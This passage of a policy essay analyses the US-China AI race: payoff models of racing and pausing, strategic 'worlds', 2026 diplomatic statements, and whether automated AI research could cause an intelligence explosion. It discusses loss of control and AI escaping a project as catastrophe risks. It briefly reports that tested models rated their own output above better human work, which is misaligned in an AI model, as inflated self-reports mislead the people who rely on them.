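The first revision cuts the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. This does not change either state's best reply, because a state still gets 1 rather than 0 by racing against a rival that races. The best reply begins to change only when the paper lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not get a DSA. Once the paper also raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, a state does better to hold back if its rival holds back, though it still does better to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each state will hold back if it trusts the other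 to do so.

Catastrophic risk could change the decision by itself if it also made racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. It might, since AI can escape from a lone project too. A large enough risk could even make it better to stay out when a rival is already racing. If the payoff when both race fell to −1, for example, a state would do better to stay out and get 0. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that extinction may be much worse than a rival's DSA but does not include this difference in its payoffs.

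How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. With the payoffs in the fourth row, holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better if p is above one-third. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, p only has to be above one-ninth, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect. The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* only rank the outcomes, however, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

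A state's own behaviour also affects p. In 2025 *Against racing to AGI* argued that no race to AGI had begun, and that starting one would persuade a rival to join. In September 2026 Americans talked of winning, which gives Beijing less reason to expect restraint.

### Four strategic worlds

Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma may depend on how close they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a catastrophe that would harm both states equally. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. The harm from catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, so C = 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely is good.

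Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about how much a head start matters. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, the racing state's chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). This is 0.57 when C = 1, so the state races, but 0.45 when C = 2, so it pauses.

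Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, and which happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The model's formulas give the following boundaries when applied to the same kind of contest.

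| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Never | C below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that the incentive to race is strongest near parity, where cutting corners is most likely to change who wins. At exact parity, the two states can get stuck in a race unless losing control would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. That threshold falls to 4.3 times when the leader has a 73% chance of winning and to 1.4 times when it has an 88% chance.

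However, a lead makes the follower less willing to pause. The cost needed to make the follower join a pause rises from 1.6 at parity to 3.9 when the leader is 95% likely to win, because a follower that pauses is almost sure to lose. In this model, a large American lead would therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

Lower stakes would make a joint pause easier to achieve. If the loser kept 30% of what the winner got, the cost needed for a joint pause at parity would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes a pause more attractive.

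The results depend on some strong assumptions. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. In the model, each state chooses only once, and the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. Both states also have the same C, though Washington and Beijing may view the danger very differently. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and another co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

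Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. Much of this evidence is American or European, and polls of Americans reveal little about what China's leaders think.

### The statements of November 2026

Better evidence about China came on November 16, 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may only be the journal's view, and the article did not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence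 burst".

Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

This was a change of tone for Trump, who had resisted curbs at the White House summit in September while Xi urged safeguards, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. That summit did produce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is to cover risks and benefits, and the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US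 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Such a channel could make MAIM less dangerous, because a government whose data centre failed could ask questions before blaming its rival.

The November statements commit neither country to much. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding on military AI would work. The reported statements do not limit computing power, the capability of new models or the use of AI to do AI research. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would not prevent a DSA either. A state could use AI to design its weapons and find its rival's submarines, and still leave the decision to attack to a human.

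## The view that rival states can coexist without a winner

If AI never gives any state a decisive advantage, states cannot win one by racing and need not sabotage rivals to prevent one. People who expect this may still think AI is important. The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, is a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage". Wang wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its factories and get companies and workers to use AI, but sees no clear point at which the contest with China would end.

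### Two countries that lead in different things

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, developed this idea into a forecast in *The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article. He predicted "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which two powers would be far ahead of everyone else, but in different areas. The United States would keep its lead in the most advanced models and the services that run on them. Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure.

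The forecast assumes that an edge in one part of the competition does not automatically carry over to the others. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races. Countries compete to innovate, to bring AI into their national security agencies, to bring it into their economies, and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks countries should avoid.

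The United States and China each have a large lead in a different area. Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. But China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). Kahl worries about the robot gap because a country that designs a better missile still has to build it. China can also offer poorer countries a state-subsidised package of good-enough models, data centres, power and roads in markets where American companies see too few paying customers.

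In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, drew a similar picture in Foreign Affairs. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they think the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. They also think either country could exhaust itself. In 2024 the American government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a strategic monopoly, so expecting two AI powers for now doesn't rule out fearing that one will leap ahead.

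Kahl's forecast depends partly on policy. He thought a divided order had become more likely because Washington decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. The United States has since been tightening its export controls. The forecast also assumes that computing power does not decide everything. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years.

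A world with two AI powers might leave other countries far behind. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and three from Europe. Segal warns that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, middle powers will never catch up. In that case, China might not catch up either, since it has so much less compute than the United States.

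Even if neither country wins, they could still fight. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that China controls many of the raw materials, magnets and batteries that robots need. Both countries also want the advanced chips that Taiwan makes. Each could do the other great economic harm, which might restrain them or give them something to fight over. Experts at panels held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that the two countries' different approaches to AI, combined with limited transparency, could make miscalculation more likely.

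### How AI would have to turn into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but argues that it would not automatically make its owner dominant. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and then turn the results into wealth or influence. That might sometimes be unworkable.

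Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could raise or lower a state's power. The table's right-hand column adds a judgement about which of them need a sudden leap in capability.

| Mechanism | Does it need a sudden leap? |
|---|---|
| Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity | No. Small differences in growth add up over years |
| Influence over the global information environment | No. It grows as more countries use one side's AI |
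| New military capabilities | Not for an edge, but probably for disarming a nuclear-armed rival |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | No, though a leap leaves less time to notice mistakes |
| Downstream political effects | No, though sudden change is harder to absorb |

Through the fourth and fifth mechanisms, a country's lead in AI could easily weaken it at home or abroad. Kahl expects AI to take entry-level office jobs first. He thinks the Chinese government will accept automation more readily than the American public will, because China's population is ageing and shrinking.

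Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. An advantage that comes from sole possession of AGI can exist only in the third phase. If that phase lasts a few weeks, the leader has little time to exploit the advantage, but if it lasts five years, the case for coexistence looks much weaker. The phases may also blur together, because AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight.

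Stokes sees a Chinese monopoly on AGI as a risk. He recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place can still catch up. But he also wants officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI at all.

Such a race may be less likely than many Americans assume. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI development in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The government's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on using AI throughout existing industries than on building AGI.

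### Why adoption may matter more than invention

China's emphasis would be shrewd if the political scientist Jeffrey Ding is right about general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses across the whole economy. He argues that power shifts towards the country that spreads such a technology most widely, even if another country invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading new methods of machine manufacture through its economy and became the leading economic power.

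Ding and Allan Dafoe applied this history to AI in 2023. *Against racing to AGI* reports that they think it rather unlikely that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help make them.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that AI may resemble electricity in its early days, when factory owners used it only to replace their central source of mechanical power. They estimate that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet in February 2026 they judged that output on this scale had not changed the foundations of national power. They thought that people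 might not have learned how to use it, or that the models might not be good enough yet. In the second case, a new generation of models could suddenly make many more uses possible, and being first to build it would matter a great deal.

In interviews, national security leaders often called adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's military impact was "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another expert thought officials had enough information about AI but did not believe it viscerally.

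These interviews are good evidence about how slowly military institutions change, because nearly all the interviewees had tried to change them. They are weaker evidence about what very advanced AI could do. OpenAI also sells AI to governments, so it benefits if they think adoption is urgent.

Ding's history has two limits as a guide to AI. Unlike a steam engine, AGI might do much of the work of installing itself, including rewriting software, retraining staff and planning new production lines. Some uses of AI, such as hacking, also need little adoption.

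The adoption argument is also compatible with one state winning. Britain and the United States each became the leading economic power, although this took decades and neither dominated the world completely. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described to Pruet and colleagues how a winner might emerge faster. A country could get powerful AI first, keep quiet about it, and use it to put fusion power on the grid or develop a $500 electric car. Such a country's advantage would come from combining invention with adoption, and Fitch thought it could own the world's economy.

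### Why the gap may matter more than the level

Another argument for coexistence would hold even if states could put AI to military use very quickly. It builds on *Against racing to AGI*, which questions whether a state would have a DSA over a rival whose AI is one level behind. A state with AI at level 30, for example, might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

An AI that could have conquered the world of 2026 might give the state that builds it only a modest edge, because its rivals would have advanced too. An AI that could break into every military network in use today, for example, would be devastating if one state had it now. But by the time a state builds one, a rival slightly behind would have used an AI almost as good to repair many of the same flaws. The rival's drones, sensors and plans would also be nearly up to date.

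If the follower is three months behind and AI improves by two levels a month, the follower is six levels behind, whether the leader has reached level 30 or level 300. If a decisive strategic advantage requires a gap of 15 levels, the leader never gets one. To reach that gap with a three-month lead, AI would have to improve by five levels a month.

Suppose instead that both countries are at level 15 when the leader discovers how to improve by ten levels a month. The follower makes the same discovery three months later, and progress stops at level 45.

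| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The gap reaches 15 levels halfway through the second month and falls below 15 again halfway through the fifth, so the leader has a decisive strategic advantage for three months. If progress did not stop, the gap would stay at 30 levels for as long as the follower remained three months behind.

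Military problems are unevenly spaced in difficulty, so a small gap in capability sometimes matters a lot. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps, which are moves that look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only ten decisions ahead, a system that can plan only nine ahead will fall into it. In this case, the level matters as well as the gap, because a one-step lead has a large effect only when it crosses such a threshold. A rival one step behind might lose a few battles this way before it caught up, but that would still leave the leader far from world domination. Crossing a threshold would be much more serious if it exposed the rival's nuclear forces.

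The level of a rival's AI also matters for harms short of domination. In a study summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Daniel Remler argues that advanced Chinese AI threatens American security however large the American lead is. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill people even if the country attacked has the better AI. Parity may therefore protect a state from conquest but leave its citizens exposed to such attacks.

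### When coexistence would break down

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that the right strategy depends on how AI develops. If progress eventually hits limits and AI remains much better at some tasks than others, they think adoption should take priority over unlimited spending on frontier AI. But if AI becomes superintelligent and can keep improving itself, even a narrow lead could be decisive. Anyone who expects coexistence must therefore expect AI to improve in fairly small steps, or slowly enough for the trailing state to respond to each one.

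Even after a very fast leap, the leader would have to act before the follower caught up, which takes three months in the example above. That is long enough to launch a cyberattack with software the leader already has, but probably too short to build thousands of missile interceptors unless AI has also transformed its factories. The coexistence view is therefore weakest if software alone could give the leader a decisive advantage.

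The leader would also have to trust its own advantage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that neither side could be confident of winning, because weapons often perform unexpectedly in war and rivals hide what they can do. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, was inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. A leader that cannot rule out such surprises has good reason to hesitate. But the essay concedes that explosive progress could make one side so much stronger that the outcome would be clear.

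The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to force the Soviet Union to disarm. It had few bombs at first and would have faced a terrible war in Europe. A country that trails in AI could not count on the same restraint from a leader that expected to win quickly and lose very little.

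## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough to make a small lead large

AI is most likely to improve too fast for a trailing state to respond if AI systems take over AI research. Better AI would then do more research, which would produce still better AI. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. The explosion could fail to start, or soon stop, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last or if research runs short of something AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments.

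### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to halve the computing power each researcher needs, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next halving takes more papers, because the easiest ideas have already been found. The table follows two examples through four halvings. In one, each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it takes 1.5 times as many.

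| AI researchers | Papers (three times as many each time) | Months | Papers (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both examples. But the number of researchers doubles with each halving, so progress slows only if the next halving takes more than twice as many papers. In the faster example, the halvings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Real progress would hit physical limits before then, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

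### The growth equation

The toy model is a simple case of an equation that economists use for technological progress in general, and which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as follows:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI software, here the amount of useful work that AI does per unit of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
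- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. It is at most 1, and lower if researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If research effort stays the same, this rate falls as A rises because ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes a growing number of researchers.

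If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then becomes a constant × A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as software improves only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research effort outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Economists usually express the condition for acceleration as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to be above 1.

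Economists can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubles every six months and research effort doubles every year, r is 2.

Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when Eth and Davidson wrote. They expected the doubling time to fall to a month or two once AI did the research, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If λ is 1, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in less than a year. Even a feedback loop that slows down could therefore open a large gap between two countries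 for a while.

### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several kinds of software. Most come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

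They put most weight on computer vision, the closest of these fields to today's leading AI. The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. They calculated it by dividing a 28% yearly improvement in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in research effort, which they inferred from the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates.

These estimates cover efficiency but leave out some other kinds of progress, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. Eth and Davidson thought that these could each raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because past software progress happened while researchers were getting more chips every year, which they would not in an explosion on fixed hardware. Their final range therefore runs from a rapid fizzle, in which each doubling takes twice as long as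 the last (r = 0.5), to an explosion, in which each takes about 71% as long (r = 2).

Later work has not narrowed the estimates of r much. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that the data are weak, the models are misspecified, and much progress is likely only with experiments. A reader raised a similar objection to Davidson and Houlden's follow-up forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, commenting that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence.

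Tadepalli objects that the equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve quickly, because with efficiency gains alone the tasks left to humans would limit overall progress, and with capability gains alone the same AI workforce would have to cover more and more tasks.

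Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion.

The simulations are more informative about how much the answer depends on the rate of progress in efficiency. None of the fifth with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. The model also doesn't allow for AI with better research judgement than any human, which probably makes an explosion look too unlikely, and it leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes one look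 too likely.

### What acceleration does to a three-month lead

If AI software doubles in quality every six months in both countries, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 2^(3/6), or 1.4, times as good as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's software eight times as good, though the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader.

How the lead changes after the leader hands its research over to AI depends on r. The table below shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's. The leader hands its research over in month 0, and its software takes a month to double in quality for the first time. The follower's software keeps doubling every six months until month 3, when the follower also hands its research over to AI and then progresses as the leader did. If r is 2, the equation gives infinite progress during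 the fourth month, so that column assumes that progress stops once software is 1,000 times better than at the handover.

| Month | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2, with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 68 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 8 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 172 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 8 | 1 |

With r at 0.5, the follower speeds up and starts to close the gap as soon as it automates its research, because the leader has already slowed down. With r at 1, the gap stays the same size. With r at 2, the leader pulls hundreds of times ahead, and the follower starts to catch up only after the leader has run out of improvements, drawing level about three months later.

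A country with software 500 times as good as its rival's can get much more research and other mental work out of each chip, but that does not make it 500 times as powerful. It has only a few months to turn that extra work into a weapon or a defence that its rival can't match.

The table assumes that both countries have equal compute. If r is 1, Parrack's estimate of the American advantage in compute implies that each of the follower's doublings takes 1.9 months instead of one. The leader is then about 150 times ahead after a year, and its lead in time also grows. The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, although copying and theft could shorten the lag.

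### Whether experiments need more compute than AI can replace

The main brake on an intelligence explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. A lab that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips might find most of them waiting for experiments to finish.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

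*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r still only has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, R stops growing once it reaches the ceiling, and growth can keep speeding up only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

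They estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper over those years relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis two ways. One counts all the compute a company uses for research. The other counts how many experiments the company could run at the size of its best current models.

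| Data used | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The results support opposite conclusions. A σ of 2.58 means that researchers can readily replace compute. The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value σ can take in theory, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ so much because the best models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

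Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below the critical value of 1, so even the more favourable version depends on how compute is priced. They also had to assume that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, which means assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

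The disagreement is over whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson add that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. This gain doesn't help if only frontier-sized experiments are useful, because better software also advances the frontier model that experiments have to match.

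A study by Gundlach and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that software can improve rapidly on fixed hardware. They retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit depended on how much compute went into a model, so a country whose stock of chips stopped growing might soon run out of such gains. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for other ideas.

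Training the most advanced models has also taken months. If each generation takes two months, a country with a three-month lead can finish only one new generation before its rival starts. Eth and Davidson expect labs to shorten training as software improves. For example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency could let a lab train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would add to the delay between generations.

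If compute does limit AI research, a sudden leap is less likely, but the American lead in chips matters more. China could not make up for having fewer chips by running better software, because research using that software would also be limited by the compute available for experiments.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing much of the work inside at least one leading lab. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged there in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview let them produce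 about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude was best at tasks with a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

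In another experiment, AI agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% of it, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

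The results on research judgement are more mixed. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

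Humans were also becoming the bottleneck. Claude produced code faster than people could review it, and staff had more ideas than the company could pursue. If AI eventually builds its successors without human help, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods.

All this is good evidence that AI makes one American lab more productive. But an intelligence explosion requires more than a large one-off gain in productivity. Each improvement in AI has to raise research output enough that the next improvement comes sooner.

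Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's capability index to estimate how large the speed-up must be. They multiply the return to research, which they put at 1, by the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, and then by 6.5, a measure of how strongly better software raises the index. The result must exceed 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

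Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the leading Claude models on sale improved by 16 points. If Anthropic's staff did become four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although they think it was getting stronger.

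That conclusion depends on the assumed growth rates. The return of 1 comes from assuming that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a 9% gain would exceed. But research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

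Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. One score is weak evidence of acceleration, and the index doesn't show how much of an improvement came from better software and how much from more chips.

The index is more useful for comparing countries. At 14 points a year, China's average lag of seven months is about eight points. If AI research sped up in both countries, the gap in points would grow while the lag in months stayed about the same. If the lag in months also grew, China would really be falling behind.

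Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by humans. Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so the test is weak evidence about the engineering that Claude does at Anthropic. But it found weaknesses in judgement, where Anthropic's staff also still do better than Claude in AI research. These weaknesses could keep AI research dependent on humans in both countries and limit how far a leader could pull ahead.

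Less is known about research inside Chinese labs. Zhipu aims to build a self-training model, which suggests that China would not be starting from nothing if an American lab automated its research. But this aim is not evidence that Zhipu can build such a model, and it doesn't indicate how many months would pass before a Chinese lab also automated its research.

Acceleration might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. In that case, a country might gain a large lead in hacking, where an attacker can test whether a break-in works, but only a small one in building drones. The acceleration might also be brief. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once, so AI could quickly use up the gains in the areas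 where it helps most.

### What would settle the matter

The most informative measurement would be how quickly software improves when compute stays fixed. The feedback loop would be accelerating if each new generation of AI took less time than the last to double efficiency on the same chips, and slowing down if each took longer, even if engineers were producing far more code. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

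Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Cunningham and colleagues also want labs to publish how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these.

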